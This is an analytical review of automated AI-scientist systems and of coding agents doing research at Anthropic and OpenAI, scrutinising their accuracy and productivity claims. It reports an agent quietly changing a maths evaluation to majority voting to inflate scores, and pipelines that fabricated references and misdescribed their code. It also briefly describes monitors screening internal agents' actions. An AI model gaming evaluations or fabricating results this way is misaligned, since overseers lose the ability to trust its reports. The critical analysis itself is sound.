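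Ghareeb and colleagues report that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry AMD, but they traced Robin's choice of Y-27632 to a single paper showing that it restored phagocytosis in RPE cells from human donors. Other researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for wet AMD. The search strategy also had a precedent in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform* (Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues, 2020), which looked for compounds that increase phagocytosis in RPE cells.

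Critics on social media called the discovery obvious in retrospect. Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, told The Scientist in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that patients would benefit however obvious it was. Robin's makers also conceded that the discovery was not a "move-37" moment, a reference to a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo. Like Co-Scientist's hypothesis about phage tails, the discovery combined closely related published facts. Such connections can still be useful, because drug researchers sometimes take a decade or more to notice them.

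### Kosmos and its shared record

Robin passed little information between its agents, which limited how long it could build on its own results. Kosmos addresses this with what its builders call a world model. In other areas of AI the term usually means a learned simulation of an environment. Here it means a structured record of what the agents have found so far. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe how the system uses it:

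1. A scientist supplies a research objective and a dataset of up to about 5 gigabytes.
2. Kosmos starts up to ten tasks in parallel. A data-analysis agent or a literature-search agent carries out each one.
3. Kosmos adds a summary of each result to the world model.
4. It consults the updated world model to choose the next tasks and repeats the cycle, for up to 12 hours.
5. When it judges the objective complete, it writes three or four reports. Each statement cites either a paper or the notebook that contains the analysis.

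An average run includes 166 data-analysis rollouts and 36 literature rollouts. Together they execute about 42,000 lines of code, nearly ten times as many as Robin, and read about 1,500 papers. This is too much material for a single model call. Each agent needs only its own task, and the world model stores the results for later use.

One run shows how the cycles connect. Researchers gave Kosmos gene-activity data from the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months and asked why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where Alzheimer's disease often begins, are so vulnerable to ageing. A first analysis found that the gene *Atp10a* was more active in these neurons than in hardier ones. The literature agent identified the gene's product as a flippase, a protein that keeps certain fat molecules on the inner side of the cell membrane. Another analysis showed that the gene's activity fell with age.

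Kosmos then tested whether other flippases made up for the loss, and found that nine of them declined as well. This led to the hypothesis that, without flippases, a molecule that acts as an "eat me" signal could reach the cell's surface and prompt the brain's immune cells to remove the neuron. In the same data, Kosmos found that the immune cells' genes for detecting and engulfing such neurons had become more active.

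Human researchers found the same pattern in a second mouse dataset, though with smaller changes, and a similar trend in brain tissue from people with early Alzheimer's disease. These measurements of gene activity are consistent with the proposed mechanism, but they don't show that the signal reaches the neurons' surface or causes immune cells to remove them. Laboratory tests were under way when Edison Scientific announced Kosmos.

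This was one of seven discoveries that the builders chose to present. In three others, Kosmos reproduced results that people had already obtained. One of these concerned chemical changes in the brains of cooled mice, and Kosmos's estimates of those changes almost exactly matched the researchers' own. We would expect the numbers to agree closely because both used the same data. Kosmos also settled on the same explanation, which is more informative, although the researchers had chosen the dataset and framed the question. Mitchener and colleagues disclose that for three of the seven discoveries, earlier runs had produced different results depending on how people prepared the data.

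### Checking 102 statements

To measure accuracy more systematically, the builders had expert scientists check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The experts marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it or find support for it in the literature, and as refuted if they got a different result. The table includes the only set of counts that fits the published percentages.

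| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretation here means combining results from data and literature, which is how a report reaches its conclusions. Kosmos was much less reliable at this than at running an analysis or reporting a paper. The 58% figure is based on only 19 statements, so its standard error is about 11 percentage points and the true figure could be well above or below it. The company's announcement, *Kosmos* (Rodriques and Hinks, 2025), describes 79.4% of the system's conclusions as accurate, but that figure covers every kind of statement, and more than half were results of data analysis.

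Errors also accumulate when a conclusion depends on several statements. Suppose it needs three, each with a 79.4% chance of being right, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all three hold is

0.794 × 0.794 × 0.794 ≈ 0.50

If the conclusion needs one statement of each type and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are correct is 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 41%. Statements in the same report often share data and assumptions, so they may tend to be right or wrong together, which would make the chance higher. Even so, a discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims, and at the average rate about five would be wrong. A reader has to find out which ones are wrong and whether the conclusion depends on them.

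In another of the seven discoveries, Kosmos made a sound calculation but then drew a doubtful interpretation. It received genetic data and instructions on which software to use, and had to find proteins that might cause or prevent scarring of the heart. It identified 32 proteins, 31 of which matched those from a human analysis. It then proposed that one genetic variant affected the protein SOD2 by disrupting a site where a small RNA molecule binds, but current databases list no such site at that position.

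Mitchener and colleagues attribute many of the interpretation errors to Kosmos's tendency to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important. They also acknowledge that the test did not measure whether Kosmos chose analyses worth doing.

### Six months of work in one day

Edison Scientific advertised that Kosmos could do in a day what would take its users six months. To get that figure, company staff ran Kosmos on research objectives from seven scientists, gave them the results, and asked how long they would have needed to reach the same conclusions. Their estimates averaged 6.14 months, with a standard deviation of 2.49 months.

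Rodriques and Hinks call such estimates "intrinsically suspect" and offer two other arguments. First, the findings that Kosmos reproduced had originally taken people about four months each. They point out that nobody knows how much of that time the researchers spent on those findings. Second, they converted the system's activity into human hours, assuming 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to carry out an analysis:

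(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) / 174 = 707 / 174 ≈ 4.1 months

The 174 is the number of working hours in a month. The calculation assumes that a person would have needed to do everything Kosmos did. More than half of the hours are for reading, yet few scientists would read 1,500 papers in full to answer one question. If a scientist read a tenth of them and spent a minute dismissing each of the others, the total would fall to about 2.3 months. Some of the analyses would also have been unnecessary, since Rodriques and Hinks report that Kosmos often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant.

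The estimate also leaves out the work people do before and after a run. Kosmos performs best on clean, clearly labelled data, which someone has to prepare. Each discovery draws on eight or nine rollouts, so three or four discoveries draw on 24 to 36. If all of these were data analyses, repeating them at the company's rate of two hours each would take 48 to 72 hours. Users may also need several runs, at a launch price of $200 each, because runs with the same objective can produce different findings.

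The builders reported that the benefit grows linearly with the length of a run. The scientists estimated that a run of 20 cycles was worth roughly twice as much research time as a run of five, so the average cycle in the longer run was worth about half as much. Rodriques and Hinks expect the value of a run to start falling at some point, because longer runs are more likely to follow spurious correlations.

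Kosmos may well save its users weeks or months on a suitable problem, since seven scientists who knew their own fields thought so. But the only evidence is their impressions and a count of the system's activity. A direct test would be to give Kosmos and a group of scientists the same dataset and question, then compare the total human time each needed to reach a conclusion that held up.

### An outside test in radiation biology

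Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested Kosmos independently of its builders. They took three hypotheses that it had generated from public data on how cells and tumours respond to radiation, repeated each analysis, and checked whether randomly chosen genes would have done just as well. This comparison matters because thousands of genes vary together, so a plausible-looking correlation is easy to find.

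One hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes would respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that helps control the response to DNA damage. The data covered only four cell lines, and the correlation was weak and in the opposite direction (−0.40). About 76% of random five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat classify the hypothesis as false, but it is more accurate to say that the data didn't support it. Data from four cell lines could hardly have done so, because even a perfect rank correlation would have a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

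Another hypothesis was that the activity of two genes before radiation would predict the response of 16 breast cancer cell lines. *OGT* activity had a correlation of 0.23 with the part of the response it was meant to predict, and 34% of random genes did as well or better. *CDO1* activity had a correlation of 0.70, which only 0.39% of random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count the *CDO1* result as the one well-supported discovery. It is more interesting because radiation biologists would not usually suspect this gene.

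The last hypothesis was that 12 genes could predict how soon prostate cancer would return after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. In 248 patients, the genes gave a concordance index of 0.613. This is the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher risk score relapses first, so 0.5 would be chance. Fewer than 2% of random 12-gene sets scored as high, but 37% separated patients into risk groups by at least as wide a margin. The 12 genes may also simply reflect how fast the tumour cells were dividing. Nusrat and Nusrat therefore call this result uncertain.

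Overall, one hypothesis was supported, one was uncertain and one was false, with the failed prediction about *OGT* counted under the same hypothesis as *CDO1*. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show why the builders' accuracy figure is not enough. An expert who repeats an analysis and gets the same correlation would mark the statement as supported, even if a third of all genes showed an equally strong correlation.

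*CDO1* needs a further test, because Nusrat and Nusrat checked it on the same data in which Kosmos had found it, a limitation they acknowledge. 0.39% of 20,000 genes is 78, so dozens of genes may predict the response as well as *CDO1* does, and a system that searches all 20,000 is likely to find one of them.

Edison Scientific has since published further benchmarks, including BixBench3 (listed in *Edison Advances*), which tests agents on computational biology tasks the size of a research study. Benchmarks can show whether agents are getting better at such tasks, but not whether a particular discovery is true. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues for judging these systems by what they discover prospectively, on the model of the CASP contests, in which researchers predict protein structures that have not yet been released. For *CDO1*, a prospective test would mean measuring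 the gene in new breast cancer cell lines and writing down the predicted responses before irradiating the cells.

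## General coding agents in place of purpose-built pipelines

The AI Scientist used custom code to run and repair experiments. By 2026, coding harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex could run and repair almost any program. Several groups therefore used a harness to run their experiments and focused on the instructions, records and checks around it.

### Autoresearch: change, train, compare

The simplest example is autoresearch, a small project that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released in 2026. Its task is to improve the training of a small language model on one graphics processor. A person writes the instructions in ordinary English, in a file called program.md, and points a coding agent at them. The agent then repeats a short loop:

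1. Read the training code and the results so far, and think of a change, such as a different architecture, optimiser or batch size.
2. Edit the training code.
3. Train the model for exactly five minutes.
4. Measure its performance with a separate program that the agent may not edit.
5. If the result has improved, keep the new code. Otherwise, restore the old code.

The measure is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unseen text using the model's predictions. Lower is better. If xₜ is the best code after *t* trials, x′ is the new version and f is the number of bits per byte, the rule is

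xₜ₊₁ = x′ if f(x′) < f(xₜ), and xₜ otherwise

The time limit makes very different changes comparable, which Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* calls the cleverest part of the design. The agent must also weigh performance against simplicity. According to Verdent, a maker of coding tools, its instructions are to reject a tiny gain that makes the code much uglier and to keep a deletion that leaves performance unchanged.

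### Why the loop settles into small refinements

The loop performs hill climbing, a search that moves only to a better point near the current one. Suppose a new architecture would beat the current one after ten adjustments but does slightly worse on its first trial. The loop discards it after five minutes, before making any of the adjustments. The loop is more likely to keep a small change to the learning rate, because earlier trials have already tuned the rest of the code to the current architecture.

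Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, report that their first loop for robot navigation drifted into refining the best configuration instead of testing the hypotheses behind the experiments. They add that such loops can improve a score without improving the underlying capability, for example by changing the random seed.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the loop with older search methods on Karpathy's task. The researchers extracted 14 settings from his training code, such as the model's depth and learning rates, and chose a range for each. One older method, TPE, uses past trials to estimate which values tend to work and samples those more often. Another, CMA-ES, keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the settings and shifts it towards successful trials. Each method had 24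 hours of training time and three runs with different seeds.

| Method | What it could change | Best bits per byte, average of three runs | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | All training code | 0.9826 | 3% |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | All training code | 0.9814 | 12% |
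| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | All training code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |

The original code scored about 0.991, and the best method improved on that by only 1.7%. The agent that could change only the 14 settings did worse than random search. It settled early in a narrow region, and its average step from one trial to the next was about a seventh the size of TPE's.

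Letting the agent edit the code helped, at least with a capable model. With Opus 4.6, the agent still did worse than TPE by 0.0002, which is about a tenth of the variation between TPE's own runs. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the agent fell short of TPE, but a gap this small doesn't show which is better.

The models also tracked the search poorly. Two other methods gave Qwen3.5-27B the full history of trials, yet 48% and 61% of their trials ran out of memory, about the same share as in random search. The researchers ran Qwen with its reasoning mode off, which may have contributed. In the best-scoring method, CMA-ES tracked the search, and Opus 4.6 received its record and could replace the proposed settings in 30% of trials.

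Small refinements can still be useful. The blog VibeCodeHQ reports that Karpathy's own run of about 48 hours produced roughly 20 improvements, which added up and also worked on a model with twice as many layers.

### The Agentic Scientist: a hypothesis before each experiment

In October 2026 Sakana published a successor to the AI Scientist that tries to go beyond such refinements. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti et al., 2026) describes a scaffold that directs coding harnesses through a whole project. A harness now edits, runs and repairs the code within a single research cycle, whereas in the previous version every repair became a new node in the search tree. The scaffold works with Claude Code, Codex and two other harnesses, and switching between them made little difference.

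A project needs a working initial program, a program that scores new versions, and a description of the rules. It can also have a separate program for the final evaluation. Researchers can write these files themselves or have the system draft them from a short brief. To draft them, a design agent plans the experiment, a review agent corrects the plan, and a drafting agent writes the programs. The scaffold then runs the programs, and a judge agent checks that they match the plan and that the search and the final evaluation use different data. Drafting works for simple tasks, such as packing circles, but can fail on larger ones. Lange and colleagues prepared the five tasks in their main comparison by hand.

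Several workers then explore different hypotheses in parallel, each starting from its own best program so far. Each worker imports the others' conclusions at the start of a cycle and publishes its own at the end.

Each cycle has two agents. The ideation agent can read earlier results but cannot run experiments or change the code. It must write a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a rubric, and the scaffold rejects incomplete proposals. The execution agent then writes the code, runs it and collects evidence for each item in the rubric. This leaves a record of what the system meant to test, which autoresearch's score alone doesn't provide.

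The scaffold marks the cycle complete if the work passes the entire rubric. Separately, it records the program as the worker's new best if it runs correctly and scores higher. A program that fails part of its rubric can therefore still become the starting point for the next cycle, so the score still guides the search much as it does in autoresearch.

When the search ends, the scaffold picks the best program from all the workers and investigates why it works. One agent proposes ablations, and another rejects any that are irrelevant or change more than one thing. A writer agent then drafts the paper and a map linking its claims to the data. Ordinary software checks these links, while an audit agent looks for numbers or conclusions that the data do not support. The writer agent must correct any problems they find. These checks are aimed at invented results like those Beel and colleagues found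 in the first AI Scientist's manuscripts.

One project did go beyond tuning. It studied Doc-to-LoRA, a method that turns a document into a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, so a language model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. Long documents need several adapters, which can interfere with one another. The test hid up to four facts in a long text and asked for one of them. Over 40 cycles, the system found that redesigning the network or adding training objectives left accuracy at 51.7% or below. Choosing adapters according to the question raised accuracy to 90.8%, and preparing the text more carefully raised it to 98.0%.

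This explains a failure, although Lange and colleagues tested the explanation only on artificial texts. The improved method also needs the question before it makes the adapter, which loses part of the benefit of storing a document in advance.

Another project showed the limits of rubrics. The agents had to improve a program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems. In two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, the agent also changed the evaluation to take a majority vote over several answers instead of scoring one. This inflated the reported accuracy without improving the training. Neither the scoring program nor the rubrics detected the change, because nobody had specified that the evaluation must stay the same. The researchers found it only by inspecting the programs.

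### The ALIFE paper

Lange and colleagues also used a development version of the system for a paper accepted as a talk at ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference. They describe the paper as the work of human researchers who used the system as a tool.

The paper studies Error Diffusion, which trains neural networks by broadcasting a shared error signal to the neurons. The usual method, backpropagation, instead works backwards through the layers to calculate a correction for each connection. People chose the topic, the benchmarks and the first rubrics, one of which prohibited hidden use of backpropagation. The system extended Error Diffusion from two classes to many and stabilised the training, reaching 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits and 61.7% on a set of small photographs. People then moved the code to simulated robots and a game, and the system adapted it for reinforcement learning.

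Before submission, the researchers checked the code, the results and every reference. The draft claimed that the new method was significantly better than backpropagation in reinforcement learning. After adding a statistical analysis, they changed this to say that the two performed similarly. They also removed citations that did not support the text and added the original source for Error Diffusion, which the system had left out.

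| Stage | Words people added | Words people deleted |
|---|---|---|
| System's draft to submitted paper | 664 (17.5%) | 405 (10.7%) |
| Submitted paper to final version | 1,329 (32.8%) | 630 (15.6%) |

Each percentage is relative to the paper's length at the start of that stage. Lange and colleagues call the edits before acceptance limited, which is a reasonable description of the changes to the text. But the figures imply a final paper of about 4,750 words, and people could have added up to 42% of them. Word counts also don't measure the work of choosing the topic and checking the results.

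The three referees recommended strong acceptance, weak acceptance and weak rejection. The paper is the only one from the system that has gone through external peer review, so the result is weak evidence of what the system can do without supervision.

### ScientistTwo: improving on published papers

Google's *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, September 2026) combines a coding harness with a fixed pipeline. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 did all the programming. Each run starts from a published machine-learning paper and its code. The system lists the weaknesses of the paper's method, proposes ways to overcome them and ranks the proposals by novelty. It tests the top-ranked ones on part of the benchmark, and those that beat the published method go on to the full benchmark. A critic agent can discard an idea or send it back for tuning.

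After several rounds, the system selects the best idea, runs ablations and writes a paper. ScholarPeer, an automated reviewer, scores the draft. If the score is too low, another agent runs extra experiments to answer the criticisms. A run took 2.5 days and cost $3,765 on average, about 250 times the $15 that Sakana advertised for the first AI Scientist.

ScientistTwo beat the published results on 86 of 107 problems. Across those 86 problems, the average improvement was 25.2% but the median was 7.7%, so a minority of large gains accounts for much of the average. The system picks its best idea using the same benchmark results it reports, which tends to exaggerate the gain, as in the AgentRxiv experiments.

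Nam and colleagues give the most detail on a method for forecasting time series, such as electricity use, with the help of similar past data. ScientistTwo's version adjusts how much the forecast relies on those data and ignores them when they do not help. Across seven datasets, it lowered the average squared error by 2.5% and the average absolute error by 0.2% compared with the published method, but it did slightly worse on the electricity data.

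Two automated reviewers, ScholarPeer and the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, scored the papers. The pipeline had already used ScholarPeer to revise its drafts, but the Stanford reviewer had no part in the system's development. The table compares ScientistTwo's papers with the human papers they started from. ICML spotlights are papers the conference selected for special attention.

| Papers | Number | ScholarPeer, out of 10 | Stanford reviewer, out of 10 | Accepted by Stanford reviewer |
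|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, human | 38 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 76.3% |
| NeurIPS 2025, ScientistTwo | 33 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 75.8% |
| ICLR 2026, human | 5 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 60.0% |
| ICLR 2026, ScientistTwo | 4 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 75.0% |
| ICML 2026 spotlights, human | 64 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 96.9% |
| ICML 2026 spotlights, ScientistTwo | 49 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 69.4% |

ScholarPeer rated ScientistTwo's papers above the conference papers in every group, while the Stanford reviewer rated them about the same as ordinary conference papers and clearly below the spotlights. The revisions help explain the difference. On the ICML problems, the first round of review and extra experiments raised the acceptance rate from 46.9% to 79.6% with ScholarPeer and from 49.0% to 73.5% with the Stanford reviewer. A second round raised ScholarPeer's rate to 93.9%, but the Stanford reviewer's fell slightly, to 69.4%. The first round seems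 to have improved the papers by both reviewers' standards, but the second mainly by ScholarPeer's.

Nam and colleagues also had nine experienced reviewers compare 33 of the papers with accepted human ones. Overall, the reviewers rated the two groups equal. They slightly preferred the human papers for their methods and ScientistTwo's for their experiments.

The builders ran the integrity audit themselves on 49 papers, using a procedure from ScientistOne, an earlier system that some of them had worked on. Some had also helped build ScholarPeer. The audit checks whether the code reproduces the reported scores and follows the rules of the task, whether the references exist, and whether the paper describes the code accurately. All 49 papers passed every check.

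But the pipeline includes agents that look for three of these faults and remove them before the audit. Without those agents, one solution in 50 broke the rules, 19 of 1,840 references were fabricated, and 11 of 50 papers misdescribed their own code. The repairs are useful, but a system built to pass these checks needs other tests too. Nam and colleagues did not have outside researchers rerun the code, try the new methods on data that the pipeline never used, or send the papers to conference referees.

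### A research loop with and without one researcher's judgement

ScientistTwo's builders name moving beyond local refinements as future work. Zhang and colleagues, at the California Institute of Technology, tried to do this by changing how their agents choose and record experiments. The task was to steer a simulated four-legged robot around obstacles. They trained each control policy at a density of 0.04 obstacles per square metre and tested it at six densities. If S₀.₀₁ is the success rate at a density of 0.01, and so on, the score is

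S = (S₀.₀₁ + S₀.₀₂ + S₀.₀₄ + 1.5 S₀.₀₈ + 2 S₀.₁₂ + 2.5 S₀.₁₆) / 9

The two highest densities count for half of the score, which rewards policies that cope with conditions unlike their training.

Every experiment has a card. Before training starts, the agents write on it the reason for the experiment, the expected result and what would count as a failure. They cannot change these entries later. After the run, they add the result, an analysis of why it happened and a question for the next experiment.

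The second addition is kkanbu, a store of one researcher's values, opinions and habits of reasoning. Agents consult it when they choose search terms, propose experiments, and decide what to analyse and which direction to take next. To measure its effect, Zhang and colleagues ran the loop with and without it across 11 lines of research. Without kkanbu, the same agents made these decisions from the general instructions.

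| | With kkanbu | Without kkanbu |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Failed predictions among completed experiments | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best score from training | 88.48 | 90.96 |
| Best score with a filter added after training | 92.43 | Not tried |

Neither version went back to refining its best result. The version without kkanbu recorded a gain of 2.6 points as a failure because the threshold on its card was 3. That version reached its best score by way of two failed experiments. Analysis of those failures showed that the robot was imitating an expert program that never moved sideways in about 8.65 million recorded frames, so the agents produced new demonstrations with sidestepping and braking and retrained the policy on them.

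Agents with kkanbu tried a wider range of approaches than those without it. Only they tried changing the robot's behaviour after training, using a filter that adjusts its speed to avoid collisions. The filter raised one policy's score from 87.54 to 92.43, although the agents chose its setting from five options using the same test densities used for scoring. But kkanbu's numerical predictions were often wrong, and its suggestions led to the failures that used the most resources.

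The experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the claim that a loop with cards can avoid drift without kkanbu. It does not establish their broader conclusion that structure alone prevents drift, because both versions had the cards and the earlier loop that drifted was not part of the controlled comparison. Different researchers operated the two versions, so the differences in direction may partly reflect the operators.

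One of kkanbu's benefits, sharing failures between agents, probably does not require a record of anyone's taste. Without kkanbu, the agents could not see each other's failures, so they identified the same flaw in the expert program in seven separate lines of research before one of them acted on it. In The Agentic Scientist, workers share their conclusions after every cycle. When Lange and colleagues turned this sharing off, the search slowed down, but the final scores did not differ statistically significantly.

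## Coding agents doing research inside AI companies

Karpathy's autoresearch and Sakana's Agentic Scientist rely on general models and coding harnesses from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies also use these tools on their own research, often with models they have not released. People still set the goals, and the companies themselves are the source of most published figures on how much of the remaining work the agents do.

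### What Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides building a new model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. In engineering, staff can now give Claude a goal and let it choose the method. In research, Claude can carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person, but it is still much worse at choosing goals.

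In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, until it found the debugging flag that caused the crashes. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates a person would have needed two to three days.

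In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its production code. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025. The true share is probably higher than 80%, because the count misses some of Claude's lines, and other software generated part of the remainder. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

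The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. The share of merged code written by Claude has a similar weakness as a measure of research automation, because a line that an engineer specified in detail counts the same as one that was Claude's own idea.

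Writing code faster has also made human review a bottleneck. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change before anyone can merge it. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

### A task with a fixed score

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude edits the code, runs it, times it and tries again, much as an agent does in autoresearch. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times faster.

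The size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, as Anthropic points out, so a 52-fold speedup on this task does not mean that the company now trains its models 52 times faster. A program can become 50 times faster only if it wastes at least 98% of its running time. The rise from 3 to 52 is more informative, because both models were given the same task. The human result is only a rough comparison, since people might also find larger gains if they had more than a day.

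### An open problem with a measurable answer

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measure success by how much of a performance gap a method closes:

gap recovered = (P − P_weak) / (P_strong − P_weak)

P is the strong model's performance under weak supervision, P_weak is the weak supervisor's own performance, and P_strong is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. For example, if P_weak is 60% and P_strong is 80%, a method that reaches 75% recovers three-quarters of the gap.

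Several agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing what they found. They recovered 97% of the gap in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in roughly a week. If each of them worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as many hours to improve the score.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic offers to customers, possibly because the agents had found methods specific to the experimental set-up. Any long search against a single score carries this risk.

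*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026), compares automated researchers' results on ten alignment failures with those of 28 human researchers. The comparison was not head-to-head, so it does not establish which group would do better under equal conditions.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could make the small decisions that steer an investigation. It used 129 moments from real Claude Code sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and later corrected it. Several Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggested step or the researcher's was better.

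Anthropic tested its models on moments it had picked because the researcher chose badly. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Suppose that every decision belonged to one of these two groups, and that a fraction *d* were bad choices. Claude would then give the better suggestion overall only if

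0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*) > 0.50

This requires *d* to be above 0.68, so researchers would have to choose badly more than two-thirds of the time. The test is therefore better evidence that Claude's judgement is improving than that it matches a researcher's. The judge also knew how the researcher's step had turned out, but not how Claude's would, because nobody had carried it out. Si and colleagues found that ideas which look better on paper can lose their advantage when people try them.

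### What it means for Claude to "lead"

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale of Automation Levels, from AL0 to AL5, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that 26% of the work had reached AL4, or "leads", by August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above. The table's shares for the other levels are derived from these figures.

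| Level | What it means | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | From no AI involvement to less than collaboration | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of the work under close human direction | About 64% to 74% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI works fully autonomously | None |

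"Leads" therefore describes how Claude carries out a task that a person has requested. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system at AL5 would also identify the problem, decide what work it required, and develop, test and deploy a solution. In August, most work was still at AL3, where people direct Claude closely.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal work records, including Slack messages. A model that reads such records may miss directions that people gave in conversation, and so overestimate how independently Claude worked. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

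In an earlier survey, from August 2025, 132 Anthropic engineers reported that they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mainly tedious ones (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). The survey asked engineers about their own tasks, while the index has a model rate the company's records, so the two figures don't form a trend.

By August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. People could not follow that much activity directly. An automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. It passes about 50 of them to people.

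### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company set this goal in 2025 and judged from its own measurements that it had met it. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set research priorities, decide which ideas and results to pursue, and choose whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

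By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher by agent use used more than $600 worth of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers. The heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 worth. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets this as a measure of how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace. Running time is also a poor measure of output, because an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful.

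OpenAI sorted the text the agents produced using another Epoch AI scheme, which divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August all the categories had grown, notably technical help and monitoring experiments, but high-level planning was still a very small share. This fits OpenAI's account of who makes the decisions, although planning would have a small share in any case because it takes far fewer words than programming.

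The growth in technical help from agents has changed how people at OpenAI work together. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company's computing power had also grown significantly, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

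OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, counting only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure doesn't distinguish a brief clarification from help that saved the task from failure, and it leaves out tasks that failed despite human help.

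The interventions are consistent with OpenAI's announcement, since its definition of an intern includes human direction. But they affect how much time the intern saves, because someone has to notice when an agent goes wrong and know how to correct it. OpenAI reports that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. Its definition includes tasks lasting a few days, which are longer than those in the four-to-eight-hour group.

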